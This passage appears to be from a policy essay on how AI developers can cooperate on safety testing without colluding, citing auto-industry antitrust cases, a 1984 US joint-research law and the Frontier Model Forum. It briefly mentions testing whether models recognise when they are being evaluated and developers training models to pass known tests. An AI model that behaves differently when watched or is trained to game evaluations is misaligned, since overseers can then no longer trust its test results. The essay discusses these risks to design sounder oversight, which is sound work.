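Rival companies can use cooperation on safety as cover for an agreement to do less of it. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American car makers, alleging that they had used a joint research agreement to delay equipment for controlling air pollution. The companies settled without admitting this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. All three could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

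Companies can usually do joint research legally if they cooperate only on the research. A 1984 US law requires courts to weigh the benefits of such projects before condemning them, and limits damages for those that notify the government. Developers can therefore jointly pay for a test of whether models recognise when they are being evaluated. The legal risk is much greater if they also agree on prices or release dates, or agree not to test beyond the common standard.

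Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement, in place since March 2025, to share sensitive information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that its legal arrangements protect members' intellectual property and ensure that they comply with antitrust law. Publishing the terms of such agreements and letting a government observer attend the meetings would make it harder for members to use them for other purposes.

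Even honest cooperation can produce a weak method. If every developer must approve a test, any one of them can block it, and each may object to tests its own models would fail. The developers could reduce this risk by letting a committee like HEI's choose the methods, with outside scientists in the majority. Developers would still suggest topics, since they are often the first to know when a test has stopped working.

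The committee could also refuse to approve a test until it had caught a stated share of known faults, as the drug companies' method did. It should set an expiry date for each test, since tests soon become outdated as models improve. Each evaluator should also keep some tests of its own outside the common set, because a developer that knows every test in advance can train its models to pass them.
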